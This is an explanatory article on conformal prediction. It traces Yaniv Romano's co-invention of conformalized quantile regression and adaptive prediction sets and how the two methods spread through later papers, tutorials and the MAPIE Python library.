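# Yaniv Romano's influence on conformal prediction and its software

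## Conformal prediction before 2019

Conformal prediction turns the output of any predictive model into a range or set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the true one with a probability the user chooses. For example, a model might forecast that a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure by 12 mmHg. Conformal prediction could turn that forecast into a range of 5 to 19 mmHg, and if the user chose 90%, such ranges would contain the true value nine times in ten. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their students and collaborators developed the technique from the late 1990s on. Some twenty years later, Yaniv Romano, now at the Technion in Israel, co-invented two of its most used methods at Stanford: conformalized quantile regression (CQR, 2019) for numerical predictions and adaptive prediction sets (APS, 2020) for classification. Both fix weaknesses in the methods that were standard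 by 2018 while keeping the original guarantee.

### Coverage on average and coverage for each case

A prediction interval is a range of numbers that replaces a single predicted number. A prediction set replaces a single predicted label with one or more labels, such as "beech or hornbeam" instead of "beech". The user picks a miscoverage rate, α, the share of cases in which the interval or set may leave out the true number or label. With α = 0.1, the target is 90% coverage.

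Conformal prediction delivers what statisticians call marginal coverage. For a new case with features X and true outcome Y, the interval C(X) satisfies

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where the probability averages over all the cases that might turn up. This holds for any model and any distribution of the data, at any sample size. The one assumption is exchangeability: the order of the data points carries no information. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it. A hospital that collects its data in winter and makes its predictions in summer may well violate it.

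Marginal coverage is an average over all cases, so forecasts can achieve it and still fail for a whole group. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose forecasts have 95% marginal coverage. The forecasts could be wrong for every patient under 25 if coverage among older patients were far enough above 95% to compensate. Conditional coverage rules this out because it requires 95% coverage for each particular kind of patient.

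No method can guarantee conditional coverage without strong assumptions about the data. Barber and colleagues credit Vovk (2012) and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman (2014) with showing that, if a feature varies continuously, any method that guaranteed conditional coverage for every possible distribution would have to give intervals of infinite expected length. This is because outcomes might behave oddly at exactly one value of the feature, and no finite sample can rule that out. Barber and colleagues proved that even if we require 95% coverage only within every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population, no method does essentially better than simply giving everyone a 99.5% interval.

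That leaves room for methods that guarantee marginal coverage and merely try to get close to conditional coverage.

### Split conformal prediction

The original procedure, now called full conformal prediction, is expensive. To decide whether some candidate value belongs in the interval, one adds it to the data as if it were the true outcome, refits the model, and checks whether the new point fits much worse than the others. Then one does it again for the next candidate. In 2002 Harris Papadopoulos, working with Vovk, Gammerman and others, introduced a version that fits the model once. Its usual name today is split conformal prediction, and it has four steps:

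1. Fit a model on one part of the data, the training set.
2. Take the remaining n labelled cases, the calibration set, and compute each one's absolute residual: the distance between the true outcome and the model's prediction.
3. Sort the residuals and pick the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it q.
4. For every new case, report the interval from the prediction minus q to the prediction plus q.

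Suppose there are 19 calibration patients and α = 0.1. Then (1 − 0.1) × (19 + 1) = 18, so q is the 18th smallest of the 19 residuals. If q is 7 mmHg, a patient with a prediction of 12 mmHg gets the interval from 5 to 19 mmHg.

The guarantee follows from counting ranks. The new patient and the 19 calibration patients have 20 residuals in total, with the new patient's still unknown. Because the patients are exchangeable and none of them were used in training, the new residual is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 20th. The interval misses only when the new residual is larger than the 18th smallest calibration residual, so that it ranks 19th or 20th, which has a 2 in 20, or 10%, chance of happening. The argument does not require a good model. A bad model has large residuals, which make q large and the intervals wide, but the intervals still have a 90% chance of covering the new patient's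 outcome.

By the same count, coverage is exactly k/(n + 1) if k is the rank chosen in step 3 and no two residuals tie (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2026). It is at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The "+ 1" in the formula matters in small samples. With 20 calibration points, the ordinary 90th percentile is the 18th smallest residual, which would cover only 18/21, or 86%. The formula gives the 19th, which covers 90.5%. With eight points or fewer, the formula gives a rank one higher than the number of residuals, such as the ninth smallest of eight, and the 90% interval becomes infinitely long.

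The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets that could have been drawn. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the distribution of coverage from a single calibration set, assuming independent draws and no ties. With 19 points, its standard deviation is about 6.5 percentage points, and roughly one set in twelve leaves the true coverage below 80%. Nineteen points are enough to illustrate the arithmetic but rather few for use in a hospital. With 999 points, the standard deviation is just under one percentage point.

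Training residuals should not replace a calibration set, because the model was fitted to the training cases and its errors on them are too small. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues wrote in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) that intervals built from these residuals "can grossly undercover".

That paper did much to spread conformal prediction in American statistics. Lei, Wasserman, Ryan Tibshirani and their colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University thought that statisticians had overlooked the split version, and they released an R package so that others could use it. In one simulation, they applied ridge regression, a form of linear regression that shrinks its coefficients, to 500 cases with 490 features each. Full conformal prediction took about a thousand times as much computing time as the split version, and its intervals were only 1% shorter on average (3.35 against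 3.38). In further simulations, they used other models, from the lasso to random forests. Coverage stayed almost exactly at 90% even where the models predicted badly, but the intervals were longer where the prediction error was larger.

### One width and one cut-off for everyone

In regression, the procedure adds and subtracts the same q for every new case, so every interval has width 2q. This is harmless when the noise is about equally large for all inputs. But many data sets are heteroscedastic, meaning that the noise is larger for some inputs than for others, and a fixed width then makes intervals too wide where the noise is small and too narrow where it is large.

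Suppose the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for half the patients and 5 for the other half. To reach 90% marginal coverage, a fixed-width interval must extend about 6.4 to either side of the prediction. It then covers practically all of the easy-to-predict patients but only 80% of the hard-to-predict ones. Covering 90% of each group would take 1.6 to either side for the easy patients and 8.2 for the hard ones, so the fixed interval is almost four times as wide as the easy patients need and too narrow for the hard ones.

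Classification has its own version of the problem. The rank argument works with any conformity score, not just residuals. A conformity score is a number that is higher when a candidate answer fits the model's prediction worse. (Some authors call it a nonconformity score, which is arguably the better name.) For a classifier that outputs a probability for each label, the simplest score is one minus the probability of the true label. Calibration picks the threshold q as before, and the prediction set contains all labels with a probability of at least 1 − q, so the same probability cut-off applies to every case.

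Suppose the cut-off is 0.2 and the classifier's probabilities are accurate. One photograph gets 0.97 for a single label, so its set contains only that label and has a 97% chance of containing the correct one. A blurry photograph gets 0.35, 0.25, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10 for five labels. Only the first two clear the cut-off, so the set has a 60% chance of containing the correct label. If the classifier spreads its probability evenly over ten labels, none clears the cut-off and the set is empty, although a user would want a long list for such an uncertain image.

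Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, note that the rule produces the smallest sets on average. But it tends to undercover hard subgroups and overcover easy ones, and small sets are a questionable advantage if they come from undercovering the hard cases.

### Dividing by the local spread

For regression, a remedy existed long before 2019. A second model, also fitted on the training set, estimates how large the first model's error tends to be for a given input x. The conformity score is the absolute residual divided by this estimate, σ̂(x), and the interval for a new case is the prediction plus or minus q × σ̂(x). The guarantee still holds because both models are fitted on the training set alone, so the rank argument still applies. Every account credits Papadopoulos and his co-authors, but the dates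 differ. Angelopoulos and colleagues trace the idea to the 2002 paper, while Romano, Patterson and Candès cite papers from 2008 and 2011 in *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019).

This works well when the estimate of the spread is good. In the two-group patient example, σ̂ would be 1 for the easy patients and 5 for the hard ones, q would be about 1.6, and both groups would get 90% coverage from intervals of the right width. Lei and colleagues tried this "locally weighted" method on 1,000 simulated points whose noise grew with x. The average interval length fell from 1.247 to 1.105, and overall coverage was near 90% with both fixed-width and weighted intervals. The fixed-width intervals covered too often at small x and too rarely at large x, while the weighted ones stayed at around 90% throughout.

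The weakness of this method is that σ̂ has to be fitted to residuals from the training set, which are too small for the reason already given. Using the calibration set instead would invalidate the guarantee. Romano and colleagues argue that the problem becomes severe with deep neural networks, which often predict best when they fit their training data almost perfectly. Their training residuals are then close to zero and give very little information about errors on new cases.

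In the example with two patient groups, a network might reproduce every training outcome to within about 0.1, for easy and hard patients alike. The second model would then learn that the spread is 0.1 everywhere. Dividing all calibration residuals by 0.1 makes them ten times larger without changing their order, so q also becomes ten times larger. Multiplying by 0.1 then gives every patient the old interval of 6.4 to either side. The intervals keep their coverage but no longer adapt to each patient. Adding a constant to σ̂, a common way to avoid dividing by values near zero, doesn't restore the adaptation, because when σ̂ is close to zero everywhere, the constant dominates and the width is again the same for all patients.

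The benefit of dividing by the local spread varies in practice. In a simulation by Romano and colleagues with random forests and some outliers in the data, it shortened the average interval only from 2.91 to 2.86. Across eleven real data sets, it helped neural networks more, shortening the average interval from 2.16 to 1.81, but their training had been stopped early to avoid overfitting. When the noise is constant, the error in estimating σ̂ makes the intervals somewhat longer than they need to be.

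### Romano's path to Stanford

Romano had no part in this earlier work. According to Romano's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), Romano worked in signal and image processing up to 2018. All three of Romano's degrees are from the Technion, including a 2017 doctorate in electrical engineering under Michael Elad, with a thesis called "Topics in Visual Data Reconstruction". Romano's papers from those years are mostly about removing noise from images, sharpening them, and describing signals as combinations of a few building blocks. During a 2015 internship at Google, Romano worked with Peyman Milanfar on RAISR, a fast method for enlarging images that Google later used for digital zoom on its Pixel 2 phones.

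In 2018 Romano moved to Stanford's statistics department as a postdoc with Emmanuel Candès. Before turning to conformal prediction there, Romano worked with Candès and Matteo Sesia on "deep knockoffs", and was giving talks on the project by October 2018. It uses neural networks to find which variables matter for an outcome while limiting the share of false discoveries. Meanwhile, Candès was working with Barber, Tibshirani and Aaditya Ramdas on the gap between marginal and conditional coverage, and their paper on how far that gap can be closed came out in March 2019. Tibshirani, a coauthor of the Carnegie Mellon paper, also commented on the early experiments for CQR, and Romano and colleagues thank him for "crucial remarks".

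## Two methods that adapt to the difficulty of each case, 2019–2020

Romano, Evan Patterson and Candès released CQR in May 2019, two months after the paper on the limits of conditional coverage. Locally weighted intervals start from a predicted average and then estimate how far off it tends to be. CQR instead estimates the two ends of the interval directly. Romano and colleagues argue that estimating a mean is an unnecessary step if the goal is an interval.

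### How CQR works

The tool for this is quantile regression, which Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced in 1978. For patients with given features, the 95% quantile is the fall in blood pressure that 95% of them do not exceed. The 5% and 95% quantiles enclose 90% of the outcomes for these patients, so an interval between the exact quantiles would have conditional coverage.

Ordinary regression finds averages by minimizing squared errors. Quantile regression minimizes the "pinball loss" instead. For an outcome y, an estimate ŷ and a quantile level t, the loss is

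t × (y − ŷ) if y is above ŷ, and (1 − t) × (ŷ − y) otherwise.

At t = 0.95, the loss is 0.95 for an estimate one unit too low and only 0.05 for an estimate one unit too high. Raising the estimate a little therefore reduces the loss by 0.95 per unit for every outcome above it and increases the loss by 0.05 per unit for every outcome below it. The two effects balance at the 95% quantile, where 19 outcomes lie below the estimate for each one above.

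Estimated quantiles do not guarantee coverage in finite samples. Romano and colleagues cite earlier experiments with quantile neural networks in which actual coverage ranged from the 95% target to well below 50%, depending on the tuning.

CQR adds a calibration step. After fitting a lower and an upper quantile on the training set, it gives each calibration case the conformity score

E = max(lower − Y, Y − upper).

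The score is positive if the outcome lies outside the raw interval and negative if it lies inside, and its size is the distance to the nearer end. With a raw interval of [10, 20], an outcome of 22 scores 2 and an outcome of 13 scores −3. The correction Q is the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest of the n scores, and every new interval runs from lower − Q to upper + Q. If Q is 1.2, the raw interval [10, 20] becomes [8.8, 21.2]. If the raw intervals were too wide, Q is negative and the new intervals are narrower. With Q = −0.5, the same interval shrinks to [10.5, 19.5].

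A new outcome falls inside the final interval exactly when its score is at most Q. The rank argument for split conformal prediction therefore applies unchanged, and CQR has the same marginal coverage guarantee.

CQR is only partly protected from the overfitting problem of locally weighted intervals, though Romano and colleagues also say that it avoids the problem because its network does not estimate the mean. The pinball loss is zero whenever the estimate equals the outcome, so a network flexible enough to reproduce every training outcome would do so for both quantiles. The raw intervals would shrink to almost nothing, and after the correction all intervals would again have about the same width. CQR therefore still needs a network that has not memorized its training data. In the paper's experiments, early stopping prevented this memorization.

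### The test on eleven data sets

Romano and colleagues compared the methods on eleven public data sets, with outcomes including medical spending, bike rentals and the strength of concrete. They split each data set at random 20 times, holding out a fifth of the cases for testing, and aimed for 90% coverage. To make interval lengths comparable across data sets, they divided the outcomes in each one by their mean absolute value.

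| Method | Length, neural network | Coverage | Length, random forest | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard split conformal | 2.16 | 89.92% | 2.24 | 89.99% |
| Locally weighted | 1.81 | 89.95% | 1.82 | 89.95% |
| CQR | 1.40 | 90.05% | 1.41 | 90.33% |
| Quantile regression, uncalibrated | 1.49 | 88.51% | 2.23 | 92.62% |

With neural networks, CQR's intervals were 23% shorter than the locally weighted ones and 35% shorter than the standard ones. CQR beat both on ten of the eleven data sets. The uncalibrated networks' intervals contained the true value less often than intended, even though these networks could train on the cases that CQR had to set aside for calibration.

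Part of the drop from 2.23 to 1.41 for random forests comes from tuning that only CQR received. Romano and colleagues used cross-validation to choose which quantiles the forest should estimate for CQR, but fixed them at 5% and 95% for the uncalibrated forest. The tuning is harmless under CQR because calibration restores the coverage afterwards.

With a single correction, the misses may fall mostly on one side. A doctor might mind overestimating a drug's effect much more than underestimating it. Romano and colleagues therefore give a variant that calibrates the two ends separately, so that each has its own guarantee. It increased the average length of the neural networks' intervals from 1.40 to 1.58. The estimated lower quantile also sometimes ends up above the upper one. This was rare in the experiments, and a known method for uncrossing the quantiles cut the average length from 1.40 to 1.35.

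### "Direct application"

Three reviewers assessed the paper by Romano and colleagues for NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Reviewer 1 objected that the classical theory already covered any regression algorithm and any conformity score, so CQR was a "direct application of classical conformal prediction", with what looked like the same proof. The paper had criticized intervals of fixed width, and the reviewer asked why it was not also a limitation that CQR's intervals have a length of at least 2Q for every input.

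The reviewer was right about the theory, since CQR inherits its guarantee from the work of Vovk and his collaborators. The reviewer's point about length is weaker. In the example with Q = 1.2, the part that is the same for every case makes up 2.4 of the interval's total length of 12.4, and the rest can vary. The common part dominates only if the quantile estimates are bad. In the paper's simulation with random forests, the raw and corrected intervals nearly coincided, and their average length was 1.99, against 2.86 for locally weighted intervals.

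The chair who summed up the reviews of Romano and colleagues' paper seems to have judged it fairly. The chair accepted that one could plug any estimator into the old method, but considered unequal noise an important problem that conformal prediction had not fully dealt with in 20 years. The chair said the paper's contribution was "to work out this idea in detail".

Reviewer 2 had few complaints but suggested a different acronym, because CQR already stood for "composite quantile regression" and this paper was "likely to become influential too!" The reviewer also asked for a test on data with extreme outliers, which the published version includes.

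### The same idea in Vienna

Also in May 2019, Kivaranovic, Johnson and Leeb independently proposed a close relative of CQR in *Adaptive, Distribution-Free Prediction Intervals for Deep Networks*. Their neural network outputs a lower quantile, a median and an upper quantile, and its last layer keeps them in that order. Calibration then stretches both halves of the interval away from the median by the same factor. If the three outputs are 10, 14 and 20 and the factor is 1.2, the lower end moves to 14 − 1.2 × 4 = 9.2 and the upper end to 14 + 1.2 × 6 = 21.2. The marginal guarantee is the same as CQR's. The median also serves as a point prediction that always lies inside the interval, and on four real data sets it was about as accurate as the prediction of a network trained for point prediction alone.

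Kivaranovic and colleagues went further than CQR by seeking a coverage guarantee for the particular calibration set used, whereas split conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average over possible calibration sets. Their second procedure tries K quantile levels and picks one whose intervals cover at least 1 − α of the n calibration cases. The probability that true coverage is more than ε below the target is then at most K × exp(−2ε²n). With ten levels and 25,000 calibration cases, as in their simulation, the probability that coverage falls below 89% when the target is 90% is at most 7%.

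They also note that when the noise varies, fixed-width intervals can be shorter on average than the ideal ones. The CQR paper's two measures, average length and marginal coverage, are therefore only indirect evidence that a method adapts well to each case.

That September, Sesia and Candès (2019) provided more direct support in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*. They assumed that the data are independent draws meeting a mild regularity condition and that the quantile estimates converge to the true quantiles as the data grow. Under these assumptions, they proved that CQR's correction tends to zero and its intervals converge to those given by the true quantiles. Coverage then approaches 1 − α for almost every kind of input. Fixed-width intervals lack this property when the noise varies across inputs, however good the model. The theorem also holds for the Vienna method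 and for a third version that Romano had suggested in conversation, which widens each interval in proportion to its length.

The versions differ on finite data. Suppose calibration widens the raw interval [10, 20] to [8.8, 21.2]. Under CQR, a narrower raw interval of [10, 11] also gains 1.2 at each end and becomes [8.8, 12.2]. Under Romano's proportional version, it gains only 0.12 at each end. Plain CQR had the shortest average intervals on all twelve data sets that Sesia and Candès tried, with a lead over the runner-up of between half a percent and about 6%, although the proportional version sounds more sensible and would address Reviewer 1's complaint about length. The Vienna method sometimes produced extremely wide intervals because it divides by the distance between two estimated quantiles, which can be close to zero.

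Candès co-invented CQR and co-wrote this comparison, so the results are not independent, and they show each method at its best setting. The margins are small enough that other benchmarks might well rank the three methods differently. The paper's practical advice is probably more useful. It recommends training on 70% to 90% of the data, rather than the half used in the CQR experiments.

### APS: adding up probabilities

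CQR applies to numerical outcomes. A year later, *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2020), to which Romano and Sesia contributed equally, addressed the corresponding problem for labels. Its method, now usually called APS, fixes the total probability of the set of labels rather than a probability cut-off for each label, as the standard method does.

The starting point is an imaginary oracle that knows the true probability of each label. To cover 90% of cases of a given kind, it ranks the labels by probability and adds them to the set until their total reaches 0.9. The last label usually pushes the total past the target, so the oracle sometimes leaves it out at random, just often enough to make the coverage exact. For example, if the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the target is 50%, the top label alone covers 60%, so the oracle drops it one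 time in six and returns an empty set.

Real classifiers only estimate these probabilities, and often badly, so APS calibrates the total:

1. For each calibration case, rank the labels from most to least probable according to the classifier.
2. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1. The score of a label is the total probability of all labels ranked above it, plus (1 − u) times its own probability.
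3. Take the score of the true label in each of the n calibration cases. The threshold is the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest of them.
4. For a new case, draw a new u and keep every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With the same three labels, a calibrated threshold of 0.93 and u = 0.5, the top label scores half of 0.6, or 0.30. The next scores 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, and the last 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. Only the first two are within the threshold, so the set contains two labels. The third would be included if u were above 0.7, which happens 30% of the time. If the classifier's probabilities are right, the set therefore contains the true label in 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 93% of such cases, which equals the threshold.

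The algorithm in the APS paper has a misprint in its definition of the threshold, with "largest" in place of "smallest". Sesia and Candès's description of CQR has the same error. With 19 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the threshold should be the 18th smallest score. The 18th largest is the second smallest, so using it would produce sets that cover 10% of cases instead of 90%.

The random number trims the sets. It also makes the true label's score equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, for easy and hard inputs alike, if the classifier's probabilities are correct. One threshold then gives the same coverage for every kind of input. A fixed probability cut-off can give different coverage for easy and hard inputs, even with a perfect classifier.

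The photographs from the discussion of cut-offs show the difference. With accurate probabilities and a threshold of 0.9, the blurry photograph (label probabilities 0.35, 0.25, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10) gets four labels instead of two, and its coverage rises from 60% to 90%. An image with ten equally likely labels gets nine of them instead of none. The clear photograph, which has one label with probability 0.97, gets that label 93% of the time and an empty set otherwise. The oracle would do the same, but an empty set is an odd result to give a user for an obvious picture.

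APS has the same marginal guarantee as split CQR, whatever the classifier. Romano and colleagues also extended it to two existing procedures, cross-validation+ and jackknife+, which train several models, each without some of the cases, and score every case with a model trained without it. This avoids permanently setting data aside. The guaranteed coverage falls to roughly 1 − 2α, or 80% for a 90% target, although the coverage observed in the experiments was around 90% or higher.

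### How well APS adapts

Romano and colleagues measured something close to conditional coverage for APS, which they had not done for CQR. They searched the feature space for the slice with the worst coverage among those holding at least a tenth of the cases. To avoid exaggerating the problem, they chose the slice on one part of the test data and measured coverage on the rest. A method with true conditional coverage would get 90% on this test, but they warn that a method can get 90% without having true conditional coverage.

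Romano and colleagues adapted the measure from *Knowing what you know* by Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi, who had independently set out to fix the same weakness and posted their paper in April 2020, while work on APS was under way. Their method keeps the classifier's ordinary scores and uses quantile regression, as CQR does, to learn a different cut-off for each input. According to Romano and colleagues, this method needs an additional split of the data and requires both the classifier and a second model to be accurate.

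In simulations with ten classes, all methods had 90% marginal coverage. Given the true probabilities, APS also reached 90% on the worst slice, while the fixed cut-off and the method of Cauchois and colleagues fell clearly short. APS stayed very close to 90% when a support vector classifier estimated the probabilities, and was slightly below 90% when a random forest did.

Results were similar on a data set of protein levels in mice, with eight classes. With a neural network and 500 cases for training and calibration, split APS covered 89% of the worst slice and the cross-validated version 91%, compared with 83% for the fixed cut-off. The rival method covered 79%, or 81% after Romano and colleagues replaced its unstable quantile network with a random forest. APS produced slightly larger sets, averaging 1.11 labels when they contained the true class, compared with 1.00 for the fixed cut-off.

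On the MNIST handwritten digits, APS worked better with a neural network than with a random forest. With the neural network and 10,000 images for training and calibration, split APS covered 90% of the worst slice and the fixed cut-off covered 87%. With the random forest, APS covered only 88%, hardly better than the other methods, and its sets were larger than theirs. Its marginal coverage was still 90%, as the theory guarantees. APS equalizes coverage only as far as the classifier's probability estimates reflect the difficulty of each case, and Romano and colleagues attributed the shortfall to poor estimates from the forest.

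A valid set can also be so large that it is nearly useless. On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, simple classifiers applied to compressed images produced sets that contained almost six of the ten labels on average. Later that year, other researchers introduced RAPS, a modification intended to produce smaller sets.

The reviews on NeurIPS's page for *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (2020) were more favorable than those for CQR. Reviewer 2 still questioned the paper's novelty, because earlier papers had done most of the hard theoretical work and this one might be seen as a specialized version of them. But the reviewer thought the new score was important and had not been obvious beforehand, though it seemed simple in hindsight. Reviewer 3 called the image data sets "boring" but clean, and did not mind that the paper said little about very recent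 parallel work.

CQR's score is a distance in the units of the outcome, such as mmHg, whereas an APS score is the total probability needed to reach the true label. In the conclusion of their APS paper, Romano and colleagues suggested trying probability-based scores in regression too, because distances make sense when the noise is constant but "may not be optimal otherwise". Reviewer 1 had made a similar point about CQR the year before.

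## How the two methods became standard in papers, tutorials and software, 2020–2026

Romano and colleagues had tested APS on problems with at most ten classes. Later in 2020, Angelopoulos, Bates and two colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tried it on ImageNet, the standard benchmark for image classifiers, which has 1,000 classes. The sets had the promised coverage, but some contained more than a hundred labels. In *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, the researchers named the method adaptive prediction sets, used it as their baseline, and changed its score to get smaller sets. They called the new version RAPS, with an R for "regularized".

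### A penalty on unlikely labels

The sets become large because of labels at the bottom of the classifier's ranking. A network with 1,000 labels gives most of them tiny probabilities, and noise largely determines their order. If the true label is far down among these unlikely labels for too many calibration images, calibration sets the threshold so high that the sets for uncertain images include a large share of them.

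RAPS keeps the APS score but adds a penalty for every label ranked below place k:

penalty = λ × (rank − k).

Suppose the classifier gives its top five labels a total probability of 0.88 and spreads the other 0.12 evenly over the remaining 995. With a threshold of 0.95, APS adds about 580 of those 995 labels to make up the missing 0.07, which gives a set of about 585. RAPS with k = 5 and λ = 0.01 adds 0.01 to the score of the sixth label, 0.02 to that of the seventh, and so on, so at the same threshold the set has only 11 labels. Calibration on the penalized scores can only raise the threshold, so the actual reduction may be smaller. The penalty changes only the conformity score, so the marginal guarantee holds for any k and λ.

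Angelopoulos and colleagues compared the methods on nine ready-made ImageNet classifiers, using 20,000 images for calibration and 20,000 for testing in each of 100 trials. All three methods covered 90% of the test images. With ResNeXt-101, the most accurate of the nine, the average set at α = 10% shrank from 19.7 labels to 2. The table gives average set sizes for four of the classifiers.

| Classifier | Same size for all images | APS | RAPS |
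|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | 2.42 | 19.7 | 2.00 |
| ResNet-152 | 2.63 | 10.4 | 2.11 |
| ResNet-18 | 5.72 | 16.2 | 4.43 |
| Inception | 6.30 | 89.1 | 5.32 |

The first column makes RAPS's gains a little less impressive. It shows the results of a rule that gives every image the same number of labels, give or take one, and so does not adapt at all. That rule also removes most of the excess, and RAPS improves on it by only 17% with ResNeXt-101. The averages also make APS look worse than it was for a typical image. With ResNet-152, APS gave at most one label to 58% of the images and more than 100 to fewer than 3%.

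Average set size doesn't show whether hard images are covered as often as easy ones, so Angelopoulos and colleagues also grouped the images by the size of their sets. A method with conditional coverage would cover 90% in every group. APS covered 88% of the images whose sets had at most one label and 97% of those whose sets had more than 100, so it covered the hard images more often than it needed to. A light penalty (λ = 0.001, k = 5) narrowed the range to between 88% and 93%. A heavy penalty (λ = 1) reversed the pattern, with 93% coverage for sets with at most one label and only 83% for sets of four to six.

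RAPS therefore needs different settings for its two advertised benefits, small sets and better adaptation. With the light penalty, the average set still had about seven labels. Reducing the average to nearly two required a penalty at least fifty times as heavy, and heavy penalties leave the hard images undercovered. The fixed probability cut-off has the same flaw, which APS was meant to fix. Angelopoulos and colleagues do offer a way to tune λ for even coverage instead of small sets.

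The RAPS paper also repeats a misprint from the APS paper. Its calibration algorithm takes the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th "largest" score, which should be "smallest", although the formula in its main text is correct.

Later authors adopted both APS as a baseline and its name. *Quantifying Deep Learning Model Uncertainty in Conformal Prediction* (2023) still treats APS as the state of the art that RAPS improves on. Researchers have also adopted the way Romano and colleagues evaluated APS. *Rectifying Conformity Scores for Better Conditional Coverage* (2025) tests regression methods by their coverage on the worst slice of the data and cites the APS paper for this measure, whereas the RAPS paper credits Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi.

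### The gentle introduction and its code

Angelopoulos and Bates, who also co-wrote the RAPS paper, did much to introduce beginners to the two methods. They released their gentle introduction in 2021 and a book version, *Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2023), in March 2023. They explain the general recipe with a fixed probability cut-off and then turn to better scores. APS is the first example and CQR the second, each with a few lines of Python and a notebook that runs the method on real data.

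The code for CQR has three statements, which compute the scores, find the correction, and subtract it from the lower quantile and add it to the upper. Angelopoulos and Bates write that quantile regression is "often the best way" to get intervals, especially if the user knows α in advance. A user who later wants 95% intervals instead of 90% has to fit new quantiles. They add that quantile regression needs only a different loss function at the end of an existing model, which may explain much of CQR's appeal to people who already have a neural network.

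Angelopoulos and Bates present a simpler version of APS than Romano's. It drops the random number, which they say people usually ignore in practice, so a label's score is the total probability of all labels from the most likely down to and including it. Without the random number, the method can return an empty set even when the classifier is almost certain about an image. If the threshold is 0.99 and the classifier gives one label a probability of 0.995, that label's score is above the threshold, so the printed code always returns an empty set. Romano's version would include the label 99.5% of the time.

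The formula in the tutorial's text avoids empty sets by always adding the label at which the running total reaches the threshold, so its sets are usually one label larger than the code's. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a threshold of 0.93, the formula gives all three labels and the code gives two. The extra label may not matter much with 1,000 classes, but it does with four. The tutorial therefore gives two versions of APS, and neither is quite the published method.

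Another small quirk in the code is that the line that looks up the threshold usually picks a score one rank too high, because of how the numerical library NumPy counts positions. With 19 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the code returns the 19th smallest score instead of the 18th, which gives 95% coverage instead of 90%. With the 500 or so cases that Angelopoulos and Bates suggest, the difference is about 0.2 percentage points. The error is safe because it raises coverage, and hardly anyone would notice it.

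The tutorial cites Romano's papers for both methods. Its historical chapter mentions APS and CQR among the recent contributions of a group of researchers, naming Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani, but Romano, the first author of both papers, appears only in the reference list.

### MAPIE

Companies tend to want a maintained library, though code copied from a tutorial is enough for an experiment. MAPIE, short for Model Agnostic Prediction Interval Estimator, is a free Python library that works with scikit-learn, the most common toolkit for classical machine learning. Engineers at the French consultancy Quantmetry started it in 2021, and Cordier, Blot and colleagues (2023) describe its design in *Flexible and Systematic Uncertainty Estimation with Conformal Prediction via the MAPIE library*.

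MAPIE's version history shows when each method arrived. The date for version 1.0.0 comes from piwheels' *MAPIE* page, which lists the library's releases.

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1.2 | 27 April 2021 | First public release, for regression only |
| 0.3.1 | 19 November 2021 | APS, under the name "cumulative_score" |
| 0.4.0 | 24 June 2022 | CQR |
| 0.5.0 | 20 October 2022 | RAPS |
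| 0.7.0 | 14 September 2023 | The APS option becomes "aps" |
| 0.8.4 and 0.8.6 | June 2024 | Repairs to the quantile formula |
| 1.0.0 | 22 May 2025 | New interface, with a renamed class for CQR |

MAPIE added APS about a year and a half after the APS paper, and CQR about three years after the CQR paper. In version 1, MAPIE's developers renamed the existing CQR class from MapieQuantileRegressor to ConformalizedQuantileRegressor, so users now write the method's name in their code.

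Cordier and colleagues recommend CQR for data whose noise depends on the input, and credit Romano and colleagues with the method and its guarantee. They cite Sesia and Candès in advising users to spend their time on training the quantile models better rather than on other versions of the method.

The code nevertheless departs from the paper in several ways. For example, MAPIE fits three models instead of two, for the lower quantile, the upper quantile and the median. The median gives a point prediction to users who want one. MAPIE does not use it in the calibration, unlike the method from Vienna.

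A more consequential difference is the default correction. Romano and colleagues' main method computes one correction and applies it to both ends of the interval. MAPIE's new class computes a separate correction for each end, allotting half of α to each, unless the user sets "symmetric_correction" to true. Romano and colleagues also tried separate corrections, which gave longer intervals than their main method. Someone who installs MAPIE because of the paper's main results will not, by default, get the version that produced them. The older class, which is still part of the new one, used the shared correction by default.

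MAPIE's documentation includes an example meant to illustrate the choice between shared and separate corrections, *The symmetric correction parameter in conformalized quantile regression*, but it is not much help. Both plots show the same coverage, 0.790 against a target of 0.80, only because the code prints the result for the shared correction twice. The accompanying text presents reflecting uneven noise as an advantage of separate corrections, but the simulated data have the same noise everywhere.

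MAPIE offers a narrower choice of models than the paper. It can train linear quantile regression and three kinds of boosted trees itself, but for the neural networks and random forests that Romano and colleagues used, the user has to fit the three required models first and pass them to the library. MAPIE also always uses the 5% and 95% quantiles when the target is 90%, whereas Romano and colleagues tuned these levels for their random forests. The library's older class sets aside 30% of the data for calibration by default, in line with Sesia and Candès's later advice to train on at least 70%.

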